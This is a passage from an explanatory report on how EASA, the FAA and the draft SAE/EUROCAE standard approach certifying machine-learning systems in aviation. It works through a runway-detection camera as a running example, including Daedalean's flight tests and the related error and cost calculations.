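The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, which certification rules for aircraft equipment seldom address. EASA uses its ethics assessment to cover part of this gap. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* links the ethics objectives to Articles 9, 10, 13 and 14 of the Act. One of these objectives is to avoid unfair bias. For example, a system that transcribes radio calls might make more mistakes with some accents, which could be unfair and unsafe.

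The EU has since postponed the requirements for high-risk systems through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The proposal for this law covered the Basic Regulation as well as the AI Act, according to a British government memorandum, *EM on proposal to amend EU regulations on AI rules (COM(2025)836)* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2026). The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists individually, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

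The delay probably makes little difference to the maker of a runway camera. The high-risk requirements will apply to the camera through aviation rules that are still in preparation, and EASA's existing limits apply in the meantime. The delay may more directly affect a flight school that uses AI to grade trainees, because the AI Act lists evaluating learning outcomes in vocational training as a high-risk use.

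### Reinforcement learning and symbolic AI in Issue 03

EASA published the proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3, and is the last concept paper that EASA plans under its current AI roadmap. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of Issue 03, describes how EASA adapts its approach to each of these three additions.

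A model trained by reinforcement learning may have no fixed set of labelled examples. A system that taxis an aircraft, for example, could practise in a simulator and receive rewards for good actions. EASA therefore extends the first V of the W-shaped process from data to scenarios, which have to be correct, complete and representative. These qualities are harder to check in scenarios than in a set of photographs, because the system's own actions affect which situations it meets. If it learns early to avoid narrow taxiways, it will get little practice on them, even if the simulator contains many.

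A symbolic system draws conclusions from an explicit collection of facts and rules. EASA distinguishes this from ordinary rule-based software, in which programmers write every rule into the code and can trace it. Suppose a system that advises crews where to divert has one rule favouring the nearest airport and another favouring airports close to a hospital. Engineers can read both rules, but still have to find out what the system recommends when they conflict. For such systems, EASA proposes a counterpart to learning assurance that focuses on the quality of the knowledge instead of training data.

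According to the essay, EASA also includes large language models in its scope and is cautiously open to ready-made ones under strict criticality limits. This could help an applicant whose supplier will not disclose its training data, but only for functions where a failure would do little harm. EASA still excludes artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do almost any task, because it considers such a system impossible to certify at present.

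### Level 3 and the credit for safety benefits

For Level 3, EASA proposes two replacements for a pilot's continuous supervision. With remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. This works only if the system detects the problem, and a network that misclassifies a canal as a runway with high confidence may raise no alert. With delegated oversight, an independent technical system monitors the AI. It would have to avoid failing in the same situations as the AI, which is difficult to demonstrate by testing.

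EASA intends both arrangements to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act. Delegated oversight may be hard to reconcile with the article's wording, which requires that natural persons can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. EASA has some leeway because aviation rules only have to take the article "into account", but lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether software can do the overseeing in place of a person.

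Issue 03 could also relax one of the limits in Issue 02. Safety assessments have traditionally covered the harm a system could do when it fails, but not the accidents it prevents. According to the essay, EASA would now consider the "net safety benefit" and could lower the required assurance level by one step. An EASA board would judge each case. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and the level could not fall below a set minimum.

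The idea is sensible, because excluding a system that prevents more accidents than it causes makes flying less safe. But the benefit may be hard to measure. Suppose crews line up with the wrong runway or a taxiway on 10 approaches in a million, and a camera system reduces this to 5. Engineers would need about 4.7 million landings with the system, and as many without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level. A hundred equipped aircraft, each landing 2,000 times a year, would take more than 20 years to make 4.7 million landings.

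EASA would also let applicants gather experience in "shadow operations", where the system runs on real flights without influencing them. These would show how often the camera identifies the runway correctly, but not how often a crew would have acted on its warning or whether pilots would check the runway less carefully because they had the camera. Engineers would need simulator trials with crews to estimate those effects.

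### When the rules could take effect

The consultation on NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026. As of 10 September, EASA had not responded to the comments, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, so it had not made a final decision. It also had not published the second proposal planned for 2026, which will connect the common framework to the existing rules for each area of aviation.

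EASA may take much longer to approve systems at the higher AI levels. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve Level 2 or Level 3A systems before 2035, or Level 3B systems before 2050. These dates are forecasts, not legal limits. NPA 2025-07 already covers Level 2, so EASA could have rules for such systems years before it approves one.

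## The SAE and EUROCAE standard and the FAA's approach

Manufacturers sell the same aircraft in Europe and the United States, so they want EASA and the FAA to accept the same evidence. For conventional software, both authorities accept DO-178C. SAE and EUROCAE hope that both will accept ARP6983/ED-324 for machine learning. The FAA supports that work but also has its own plan, which puts less weight on how developers made a model and more on how the finished model performs.

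### What the draft standard covers

Draft 7, from summer 2025, covers equipment for air traffic services and for crewed and uncrewed aircraft. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the first issue deals only with supervised learning and models that stay fixed in service. Applicants can use it only if the safety assessment calls for a level no higher than C for aircraft, or SWAL 2 or AL 3 for air traffic services.

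The joint standard's air traffic limits are looser than EASA's. Issue 02 excludes SWAL 2 and AL 3, so a developer of a controller's tool at either level could follow the joint standard completely and still have a product that EASA would not accept.

The first issue also leaves out human factors and information security. The committee has set up a subgroup for each, and EUROCAE's WG-114 lists 31 December 2026 as the date for reports on the concerns in both areas.

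Two other documents support the standard. SAE International issued the first, AIR6987, in December 2024. It is a 25-page classification of AI techniques and contains no guidance or objectives. The second, AIR6994, will work through use cases. The committee planned to publish it in the second quarter of 2026, but EUROCAE now lists its report on use cases for 30 June 2027, together with supporting information and a study of reinforcement learning. If these dates hold, applicants will have the standard for six months before they have examples of how to apply it.

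### From system requirements to software

The standard fits between existing guidelines. Engineers follow ARP4754B down to the requirements for the constituent, then the new standard for the data and the model, and then DO-178C for software or DO-254 for hardware. Bezzecchi and colleagues compare this middle layer with DO-297, the guidance for aircraft computers that several functions share.

The work inside the layer runs from the constituent's requirements to a verified model and resembles the first V of EASA's process. A constituent can contain several items, such as a chip that runs the network and a program that prepares its images, or it can be one part of a larger software item.

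SAE International and EUROCAE say that a deployed model is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A correct model can still make errors, because the requirements should include the errors expected of it. If the requirements allow the runway network to fail on 1% of images, a single wrong position is not a software fault, but code that miscalculates the network's output is.

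*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) applies the second V of the draft to a real task, assuming level C. Helicopters have no sensor for weight, so crews rely on a cautious sum of the weights of the airframe, fuel, people and cargo. The researchers' network estimates the weight at take-off from 14 flight parameters, such as speed and engine power, sampled 25 times at half-second intervals.

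They found it unclear how the constituent's requirements connect to the high-level requirements that begin a DO-178C project. Conventional requirements usually link an output to an input, but nobody can write down the correct weight for every set of 350 numbers. The researchers treated the two kinds of requirement as the same, so their software team has to test statistical statements, such as an average error below 3% of the maximum take-off weight. An authority could accept this, but another applicant could read the draft differently.

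They also require 99% confidence that the average error in service will be within 5% of its value on the test set. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, this takes about 1,500 independent take-offs, which is a practical number to collect. But the requirement does little to rule out large errors. For a 10-tonne helicopter with an average error of 300 kg, about one estimate in 130 would still be wrong by more than a tonne.

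The project also exposed a gap in the draft standard, which does not cover unsupervised learning. The researchers' system uses a model trained this way to monitor for unfamiliar inputs. EASA accepts such models only at level D. An applicant could need separate approval arrangements for a safety monitor even if the model it monitors fits the standard.

### The model description

Data scientists hand their work to software and hardware teams as a Machine Learning Model Description. According to *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025), the description must contain every operation in the network, an unambiguous definition of each, the order in which data pass between them, and the trained weights. It leaves out anything used only for training, such as the loss function. A programmer who knows nothing about machine learning should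 be able to write the code from it.

Developers then refine the description into one or more item descriptions, according to *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024). In the helicopter project, the researchers put the algorithm in one part and the weights in another. They treated the weights as a "parameter data item", the DO-178C term for data that change what a program does without changing its code. Engineers can retrain the network and load new weights without rewriting the software, but they still have to verify the new model.

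A description can be clear to a mathematician and still allow different outputs. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail in their 2025 paper:

| Level | What the description fixes |
|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematical operations |
| SL1 | The number format, and what happens when a result does not fit in it |
| SL2 | The order of every addition and multiplication, and how the program approximates functions such as exponentials |
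| SL3 | How the compiler and processor carry out each step, including rounding |

The neutral format ONNX roughly reaches SL0, though the definitions of some operations lack critical details. It falls short of SL1 because it does not define what happens when a number is too large for its data type. A signed 8-bit integer can go up to 127, so one program might compute 127 + 1 as 127 and another as −128. A working group called SONNX has begun writing a stricter version for safety-related uses.

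### Exact and approximate copies

An exact copy gives the same output as the trained model, bit for bit. If the applicant can show this, the earlier test results also apply on the aircraft. But the copy has to match the training software at SL3, and that software changes often.

An approximate copy may differ by a small margin, ε. To find a safe margin, the applicant looks at how much room the trained model has left under each requirement. For the average absolute error, the calculation is simple:

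error of the copy ≤ error of the trained model + ε

Valot and colleagues tried this on an earlier version of the weight estimator. Its average error was 0.053 in scaled units and the limit was 0.07, so the copy's outputs could differ from the trained model's by up to 0.017. They repeated the calculation for eight measures of performance. R², the share of the variation in weight that the model accounts for, gave the smallest margin, 0.008. They then compared several copies with the trained model on 4,288 samples.

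| Number format and computer | Largest difference | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, embedded processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point, Intel server | 0.003 | Yes |
| 16-bit "bfloat", Intel server | 0.02 | No |
| 16-bit integer, Intel server | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer, Intel server | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12-bit integer, Intel server | 0.02 | No |

The two 16-bit floating-point formats gave different verdicts because bfloat keeps fewer digits, so an applicant who records only "16-bit" has not recorded enough.

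The margin of 0.008 is less secure than it looks. The formula behind it limits the loss of R² to

(ε² + 2ε × |bias|) / variance of the true weights

where the bias is the model's average signed error, here 0.017 in size. This is correct if the rounding differences have nothing to do with the model's own errors. In the worst case, every difference would make an existing error larger. The average absolute error of 0.053 would then replace the bias, and the margin would shrink to about 0.003. The 32-bit copy would still pass easily, but the 16-bit floating-point copy would be on the borderline.

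The researchers also checked the margin only on samples, and they suggest replacing this check with a sound proof. They also suggest that the test set EASA specifies for the converted model (IMP-08) may be neither sufficient nor appropriate for finding implementation errors. A test set designed to represent ordinary flights may well miss the inputs that cause the most rounding.

In 2025, researchers called bit-accurate copying "a quite hard constraint", but several of them required it in the 2026 helicopter project. The project's network replaces exponential functions with simple upper and lower limits. This probably makes exact copying easier, because the usual standard for computer arithmetic fixes the results of addition and multiplication, while the results of exponentials vary between software libraries. Developers of a large image network on a graphics processor, where even the order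 of additions can change, would more likely need an approximate copy.

### Delays and disagreements

The committee has postponed publication several times. In 2024, *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* gave an expected date of the second quarter of 2025. By mid-2025, EUROCAE listed 31 December 2025, and in August the committee told the FAA it was aiming for June 2026. The target is now 31 December 2026.

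Part of the reason is that SAE's first ballot, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE, SAE finalize draft standards for AI-based aeronautical products’ development and certification* reports that the committee finished Draft 7 at a meeting in Brussels. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments from 1 August to mid-September. SAE planned a second ballot for March 2026.

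Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the main disagreements. The committee, which includes regulators, could not agree on guidance for levels A and B, so the first issue stops at level C. EASA worried that the standard would arrive too late for its rulemaking, and it was indeed still in draft when the consultation on NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026. EASA will recognise the standard only if it serves both aircraft and air traffic services, covers the whole path from requirements to the finished constituent, and draws on experience from many projects.

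The FAA has a more fundamental objection, which is that the standard focuses on the development process instead of evaluating the deployed model. If the FAA keeps this position, a complete set of training records might satisfy EASA, but the FAA might still ask for different evidence.

American manufacturers take a similar position. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* asks regulators to judge machine learning by its role in the whole system "rather than by regulating the model itself", and not to hold it to higher safety requirements than conventional systems with the same risk. The association's members would save money if regulators agreed. The first request would be hard to meet for a runway camera if nothing else in the aircraft can catch its errors. The second is fair, but it leaves open how much evidence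 is enough, because a neural network and a conventional program can need very different evidence to show that they meet the same required failure rate.

### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA signed its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* on 23 July 2024 and released it the next day at a specialists' meeting, according to The Air Current. The roadmap is a plan for developing approval methods, not a set of objectives like EASA's.

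The FAA holds that existing rules should apply wherever they work. These rules require the designer to show that equipment performs its intended function and does not introduce an unacceptable hazard, whatever technology it uses. The FAA expects the rules to be adequate for models that stay fixed in service, but it does not expect the same of the supporting guidance, because of the traceability problem identified in the 2021 gap analysis. Its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning also says that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". The FAA therefore wants to keep the rules and find new ways of complying with them.

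The FAA separates "learned AI", which developers train and then freeze, from "learning AI", which keeps changing in operation. For learned AI, engineers can complete the safety work before each version enters service. For learning AI, which EASA excludes, engineers would have to make the learning process itself safe. The FAA suggests that this might need new rules, such as ones requiring active monitoring or repeated certification, but it gives this work a low priority.

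The FAA also insists on treating AI as a computer program, not a person. When automation takes over a pilot's task, responsibility for that task moves from the pilot to the system's designer, never to the AI. A pilot who thinks of the system as a colleague may also expect it to fail as a person would. A captain may notice that a human copilot is tired before the copilot misses the runway, but a network can be accurate on one image and badly wrong on the next. For this reason, the FAA says that AI cannot be a copilot or crew member, although it can perform autopilot functions.

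Finally, the FAA wants companies to start with low-risk uses, such as experimental aircraft and small drones. On these, level D may be appropriate even for a system that could cause loss of control, while such a system could need level A on an airliner. Drone flights can therefore provide experience with functions that regulators would not yet accept on an airliner, but they will not show whether the evidence accepted for a drone would be strong enough for an airliner.

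The FAA divides approval of learned AI into two steps. Engineers first assess the model as a mathematical function, then implement it by methods the FAA calls "entirely traditional". The work on copying models suggests that this understates the difficulty of the second step, because programmers seldom have to prove that their code reproduces another program bit for bit.

### Issue papers and what the FAA asks for

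Until general guidance exists, the FAA settles questions through issue papers. Like EASA's Certification Review Items, these record how one applicant will show compliance on a new or unusual point. Collins Aerospace used the process for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, a level D function. It sent the FAA a paper describing the network's design, operating conditions, training data, training procedure and test results. The two then agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA approved as an issue paper. Collins had to describe how it trained the network, even though the FAA is wary of relying on process evidence.

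In meetings with industry, the FAA has also set out six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements and support with evidence from the deployed system. Bezzecchi and colleagues list them:

- precision: how closely outputs match the correct answers in the data
- behaviour: what the model does inside and outside its operating conditions
- expected error: a statistical measure of error when the model makes predictions
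- level of confidence: how good an output is, in statistical terms
- sensitivity: how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
- data completeness: whether the data cover all valid inputs.

Most of these have a close counterpart in EASA's objectives. Sensitivity resembles stability, and expected error is close to the error in operation that EASA wants applicants to estimate. But the list has no equivalent of repeating the training with different seeds. It also defines unintended behaviour as the model's output outside its operating conditions. Under that definition, mistaking a canal for a runway on a clear day would count as intended behaviour with a large error, so the applicant would have to catch it through its limits on error.

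In 2024 the FAA put more weight on testing when it proposed that industry write a standard for validating some learned AI as a black box, without examining its inner workings. EASA wants applicants to examine those workings as far as practicable. The FAA's idea seems workable for level D functions, because the tests needed are short enough to carry out. For the most critical functions, the tests would take too long to be practical, as Butler and Finelli described.

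The roadmap called for drafts of a policy statement and a policy memo by the end of 2024, and position papers on particular uses in early 2026. The policy statement was to include a request that applicants disclose their use of AI. The roadmap gave no date for advisory circulars, which would describe accepted methods for everyone. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page showed no drafts, so no AI policy was open for comment that day, but the FAA could have finished the documents or postponed them.

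*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 research project, examines verification methods, in-flight monitors and plans for handling failures. It recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI, whereas the FAA prefers to use existing ones.

Congress may also push the FAA to generalise from individual projects. A bill would require a public plan to improve issue papers, turn suitable subjects into stable policy and make more use of industry standards. Its main purpose is to speed up approval of aircraft such as electric air taxis (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026, *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification*). It is not about AI. In August 2026 the bill had support from both parties, but Congress was still considering it.

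### How the three approaches compare

| | EASA | Draft ARP6983/ED-324 | FAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Numbered objectives on quality, completeness, representativeness and separate test sets | A data management process with quality criteria and separate data sets | Data must cover the valid inputs; applicants describe their data in issue papers |
| Training process | Detailed records, including repeatability and the effects of chance | A process for building, training, optimising and verifying the model | Applicants describe training, but the focus is on the deployed model |
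| Generalisation | A numerical bound on the gap between training and service | The constituent must meet its performance requirements on unseen data | A statistical estimate of error, with a level of confidence |
| Explainability | Separate objectives for engineers and for users | Human factors, including users' needs, are outside the first issue | A research topic; pilots must understand the system's modes and malfunctions |
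| Criticality limits | Supervised: no level A or B, SWAL 1–2 or AL 1–3. Unsupervised: level D, SWAL 4 or AL 5 only | Supervised only, up to level C, SWAL 2 or AL 3 | No fixed ceiling in the roadmap; low-risk uses first |
| Legal status | Guidance that EASA can apply through project documents; general rules in draft | Unpublished draft, with no force until an authority accepts it | Existing regulations apply; issue papers settle new questions |

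The SAE and EUROCAE standard, EASA's guidance and the FAA's plan all start with models that stay fixed in service, keep the existing safety assessment, and call for stricter evidence for more dangerous functions. The standard and EASA's guidance also share the W-shaped process and much of their vocabulary. Pham (2024) says in *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety* that EASA's work helped shape the FAA's plan, and that the FAA wants both authorities to accept each other's design approvals.

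The maker of the runway camera would still face different demands from EASA and the FAA. EASA would require a generalisation bound, training records and explanations for several audiences. The FAA might accept a shorter account of the training but ask for more evidence about the model on the aircraft. If the camera system also planned approaches with the pilot, EASA would classify it as human-AI teaming and add objectives on how the pilot and the system share tasks. The FAA would treat it as automation under its ordinary human-factors rules, unless the AI introduced risks that other automation does not.

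The company would also need an ethics assessment for EASA. The FAA considers bias only where it affects safety. Its example is a pilot health monitor that works better for some ethnic groups than others. The designer would have to correct this because the monitor must work for every pilot.

If the company repeated all this work for each authority, it might find the camera too expensive to sell. Bezzecchi and colleagues, whose employers would bear such costs, suggest that EASA and the FAA use their existing safety agreement to recognise each other's findings and run joint trial projects. They also want both authorities to endorse the joint standard once it is published. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) expects EASA's framework to recognise the standard as a means of compliance, but the FAA's concern about process evidence makes its endorsement less certain. The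 authorities could compromise by having applicants follow the standard and add tests of the deployed model for the FAA. Until then, a company that wants both approvals would be wise to keep the training records EASA asks for from the start, because it can run extra tests on a finished model but can't easily reconstruct missing records.

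## Learning assurance tried on real systems

Daedalean built a real counterpart to the runway camera in the preceding examples, a landing system around a 12-megapixel camera, and studied it first with EASA and then with the FAA. The EASA project ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and led to the first CoDANN report, which used landing as its running example, reviewed existing guidance for gaps and introduced the W-shaped process. The second CoDANN report covered implementation, safety assessment and explainability, with Daedalean's traffic detection system as its example, according to Alcock's *Joint Machine Learning and Neural Network Study Support EASA Guidance* (2021).

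Both reports mostly discussed methods. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo et al., 2021) describes how Daedalean then applied the steps of the W-shaped process to the landing system under an FAA contract. The FAA released the report on 23 May 2022 (AVweb, 2022). The report is Daedalean's account of its own product, and the FAA states that the findings are not FAA policy.

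### The function and its limits

The system helps pilots of small private aircraft land by day in good weather. It outlines the runway on a cockpit display and shows how far the aircraft is from the correct descent path. A radio-based instrument landing system gives similar guidance but needs equipment on the ground. Daedalean also analysed a second use, in which the system would guide an autopilot, but did not test it in flight.

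| Condition | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | 0.3 to 2 nautical miles |
| Height above the ground | 100 to 2,300 feet |
| Angle of descent | 2.5° to 8° |
| Sideways deviation | up to 5° |
| Sun | more than 5° above the horizon |
| Visibility | at least 4 km |
| Runway | hard surface, clearly marked, listed in the onboard database |

The engineers added limits on the brightness, contrast and sharpness of the image, which ordinary software can check in flight.

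Two networks work in sequence. The first finds runways in the full image, and conventional software tracks them from one image to the next. The second receives a 128 × 128 pixel crop around the chosen runway and estimates six quantities, including the vanishing point where the runway's two sides would meet. A formula combines these with the runway's true width to give the aircraft's position, and a filter smooths the results. Daedalean chose not to have the network locate only the runway's four corners, because trees can hide a corner and a small error in locating one can cause a large error in altitude.

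The second network is a group of four networks that share a design but started from different random weights. Each has about 2.25 million weights. The system averages their answers and uses their disagreement to help estimate uncertainty.

### Data and errors

Annotators labelled more than 200,000 real images from 14 airports in Europe and the United States, and a simulator supplied another 30,000. About 85% of these images were used for training, and cropping, rotation and similar changes turned them into roughly 100 million examples. Daedalean stored every file with a digital fingerprint of its contents and of the files it came from, so an engineer could trace a network back to the original flights. The developers could accept or reject a whole batch of labels after checking a sample, but they could not correct individual labels themselves.

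Six validation sets, each with about 2,000 images, tested different kinds of unfamiliarity. The table gives errors partway through training for one of the six quantities, the distance in pixels from the vanishing point to the near end of the runway. If the network's uncertainty estimates were accurate, about 68% of errors would fall within them.

| Validation images | Median error | Error exceeded in 5% of images | Errors within stated uncertainty |
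|---|---|---|---|
| Random real images | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
| Simulated images | 0.8 | 7.1 | 87% |
| New approaches at Buochs, Switzerland | 1.1 | 31.9 | 80% |
| New approaches in Florida | 1.8 | 12.9 | 63% |
| New approaches at Brno, Czech Republic | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
| Runways absent from training | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

The median error on new runways was more than ten times the error on random images, some of which were taken a fraction of a second before or after a training image. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the network had memorised some aspects of the runways it was trained on. The last column is more worrying for safety, because it shows that the network's uncertainty estimates were far too low on new runways, where its errors were largest. A monitor that relied on those estimates would miss many of the errors it was meant to catch. Averages would hide this problem, because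 over all the validation images together the uncertainty estimates from the group of four were too high.

Daedalean also blurred small squares of each image to see which parts affected the network's answer. The network responded most to the runway's edges and corners and to the horizon, which is reassuring. But the published maps of these effects come from Buochs, Brno and Florida, where the network had trained on other approaches to the same runways, so they do not explain its failures on runways that were not in its training data.

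The project had no test set, which Daedalean attributes to cost and the early stage of the design, so it used the validation images instead. To illustrate a generalisation bound, it left out one runway where the errors were clearly biased and assumed that a million test images would give the same errors as the remaining validation images. On these assumptions, the margin on the average error is about 0.03, in units of the uncertainty that the network outputs.

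The calculation also treats the million images as independent. At six images a second and 90 seconds per approach, the images would come from about 1,850 approaches. If every image in an approach had the same error, the margin would grow to about 0.67. The bound therefore illustrates the method but does not guarantee anything about this network.

### The flight tests

On 31 March 2021, Daedalean flew the system in Florida on a modified Cessna 182 from the avionics company Avidyne, with FAA staff observing. The report's summary gives the number of approaches as 18, but its appendix lists 20.

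At Sebastian airport, where the training data included 25 approaches to the same runway, the system began giving guidance at 1.9 nautical miles. On the first approach it stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track most of the way. The team used GPS as the best available reference and allowed for an error of 10 metres. During deliberately sharp turns the system lost track of the runway for a few seconds, because the onboard computer could run the first network only once every 1.4 seconds.

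The network had not been trained on Vero Beach airport. On one runway the system worked well on two of four approaches. On the other two it also detected a parallel runway, its uncertainty rose, and it gave no guidance. On a second runway it performed well on all three approaches despite severe glare, but on the first it slightly underestimated the distance and height because the database had the wrong runway width. If the recorded width is 5% too small, the calculated distance will also be 5% too small, an error of about 93 metres at one nautical mile, but the outline on the display will still look correct.

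Between airports, the system briefly tracked a river whose two bridges looked like the ends of a runway. Nobody had listed this hazard in the operating conditions, and it is similar to the canal in the earlier examples.

The last approaches took place around and after sunset, outside the ODD. The distance at which the system detected the runway fell from 1.4 nautical miles but stayed above 1 until the final landing, when it did not detect the runway at all. The FAA pilots reported that they could see the runway in the evening when the system did not detect it. The camera had a fixed aperture and a short exposure, so its images were darker than the pilots' view. Pilots cannot judge from the view outside whether such a system will work, so it needs to show clearly when it has reached its limits.

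Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the system performed well and that its failures were "well understood", and they give a plausible cause for each one. But even 20 approaches without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the system fails on fewer than about 14% of approaches. The flights also did not test the detector for unfamiliar images, which was switched off because it was unfinished. In later analysis, it clearly separated ordinary images from crops without a runway.

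### How dangerous would a failure be?

In the analysis for the FAA, losing the guidance counts as minor when a pilot is flying, because the pilot can land by eye. Wrong guidance without a warning counts as major. These ratings put runway detection at level D, and guidance and monitoring at level C. With the same undetected error, an autopilot could fly the aircraft into the ground, which puts guidance and monitoring at level A when an autopilot is used.

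EASA uses the landing system as an example in an annex to Issue 02, where it assumes that even the advisory display could contribute to hazardous failures. That would normally mean level B instead of level C, and level B is above EASA's present limit. EASA's willingness to consider the product could therefore depend on whether a pilot in daylight would notice a wrong outline in time. The project did not cover how pilots interact with the display, so Daedalean's report contains little evidence on this.

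### Which objectives the project met

Issue 02 came out after the project, so Daedalean did not follow its numbered list. The table compares the project with that list, using EASA's annex and the company's report.

| Objectives | Coverage | What Daedalean did |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions (DA-03) | Met | Set ranges for position, sun, weather and image quality |
| Requirements for the constituent and its data (DA-02, DA-04, DA-05) | Partly met | Gave a sample, without a complete set |
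| Data collection and labelling (DM-01, DM-02-SL) | Largely met | Kept traceable files and inspected labels in batches |
| Separate test set (DM-06) | Not met | Planned for one but labelled none |
| Completeness of the data (DM-07) | Partly met | Filled about 700 of 1,000 position cells, with gaps in bad weather, deserts and wide runways |
| Generalisation bounds (LM-04, LM-14) | Partly met | Calculated an example with an imaginary test set |
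| Training records (LM-05) | Partly met | Published simplified training curves for the first network |
| Performance on test data (LM-09) | Not attempted | Used validation images |
| Stability and robustness (LM-12, LM-13) | Barely attempted | Blurred parts of images, but left small disturbances for a full project |
| Implementation (IMP objectives) | Partly met | Ran a prototype on a graphics processor, with software not meant to meet DO-178C |

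EASA's entries can make the work look more complete than it was. For LM-09, the annex records that a summary documents the network's test performance, although the project for the FAA had no test set. EASA explains that its examples are meant only to check that the objectives are practical, not to fulfil every objective. An entry in the annex is therefore weak evidence that anyone has met the objective.

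### The cost of the evidence

A trained annotator took about 20 seconds per image, so labelling 200,000 images took roughly 1,100 hours. The earlier estimates for test sets assumed one minute per image. At 20 seconds per image, labelling the 2.65 million images needed for a margin of 0.1 percentage points would take about 15,000 hours instead of 44,000.

Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that collecting a million images would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, and that 20 people would need about six weeks to label them. In Florida, three two-hour flights produced a little over 40 approaches of about 90 seconds each, so the runway was in view for about a sixth of the flying time. At that rate, collecting a million images would take around 280 flight hours in total.

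Training also took several attempts, and the company gives a simplified account of four for the first network. The first attempt overfitted. The second used a simpler network and more varied training images, but fitted even the training data poorly. The third came closer to the target but stopped improving before reaching it, and the fourth reached it. A real project would take more attempts, and an approved product would also need suitable hardware in place of the graphics processor.

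### Cases with easier data or harder functions

Labelling takes much less work when the correct answers already exist. Christensen and colleagues needed no annotators for their collision-avoidance networks because they had the table that the networks reproduce.

A model in EASA's annex predicts climb and descent rates for air traffic management. It falls between those networks and the landing system in how readily correct answers are available. Records of past flights can show how fast each aircraft climbed, so nobody has to label the data by hand. But the records cover only flights that took place, whereas a collision-avoidance table gives an answer for any situation on its grid.

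EASA's annex also includes an automatic taxiing system from a project with Boeing. It uses cameras to detect the taxiway centreline and any obstacles, much as the landing system detects a runway. EASA classifies the taxiing system as Level 2A because it also decides how to avoid an obstacle, while the landing display is Level 1A because it only gives the pilot information. Applicants may therefore have to meet different objectives for products with similar networks. For the taxiing system, the applicant would also have to show that a person can oversee its decisions.

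Researchers at GE chose a far more critical function for an FAA-sponsored study, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026). Their hypothetical system uses three cameras to line up an aircraft with the centre of the runway after touchdown. They assumed level A to test their method harder than an earlier level D example had, where a failure had only minor consequences.

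Paul and colleagues built arguments for the three Overarching Properties instead of working through EASA's objectives. They assessed failures of the whole system, each camera subsystem and the network inside each subsystem, and wrote requirements to contain the effects of unpredictable outputs. This links a network's errors to their effects on the aircraft, which a test-set score does not do.

The study is much less informative about whether an applicant could supply the evidence for level A. The researchers picked their example from four candidates by scoring them on weighted criteria. They gave the most weight to factors such as the FAA's commercial interest and the prospects for publication, and none to how much verification evidence already existed. This was a reasonable way to choose a case for developing arguments, but a sound argument at level A would still need evidence that failures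 are extremely rare, and the researchers call for more work on robustness and practicality.

All these studies come from people who developed the systems or the methods. The FAA pilots' remarks about the evening approaches are a rare outside observation and are less favourable than the company's summary. An independent evaluation would need evaluators to choose the runways, withhold the test images from the developers and publish the failures.

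### Progress towards approval

Daedalean's traffic detection system, PilotEye, went further towards approval than its landing system. PilotEye uses cameras to find other aircraft and shows them on a cockpit display. According to Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*, Avidyne applied in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft design. The FAA was to lead the work, with EASA validating it at the same time.

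The FAA has since released an issue paper for the technology, according to FLYING's *Leonardo Tests AI-Enabled Visual Awareness System for Rotorcraft*. Warwick's *Leonardo Flight Tests Daedalean’s AI-Based Visual Awareness System* reports that, in tests on two Leonardo helicopters, the system detected other aircraft up to 2.5 nautical miles away. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 120 knots each would cover that distance in about 38 seconds. An authority would need to know how often the system misses an aircraft and how often it raises a false alarm, which a maximum range does not show.

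PilotEye may not be the first such system to win approval. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, reported that the first applications might be systems that warn crews of a runway overrun, followed by traffic detection, all within 12 months. Daedalean predicted that PilotEye would be the first certified AI application in a civil cockpit. None of these accounts reports an approval of either kind of system.

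The level D altitude adviser from Collins Aerospace is the clearest example of progress with an authority, because the FAA has approved its method of compliance. The approval settles what evidence the company must produce, but the FAA still has to judge that evidence before the product can enter service.

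## Whether AI-automated development could supply the evidence

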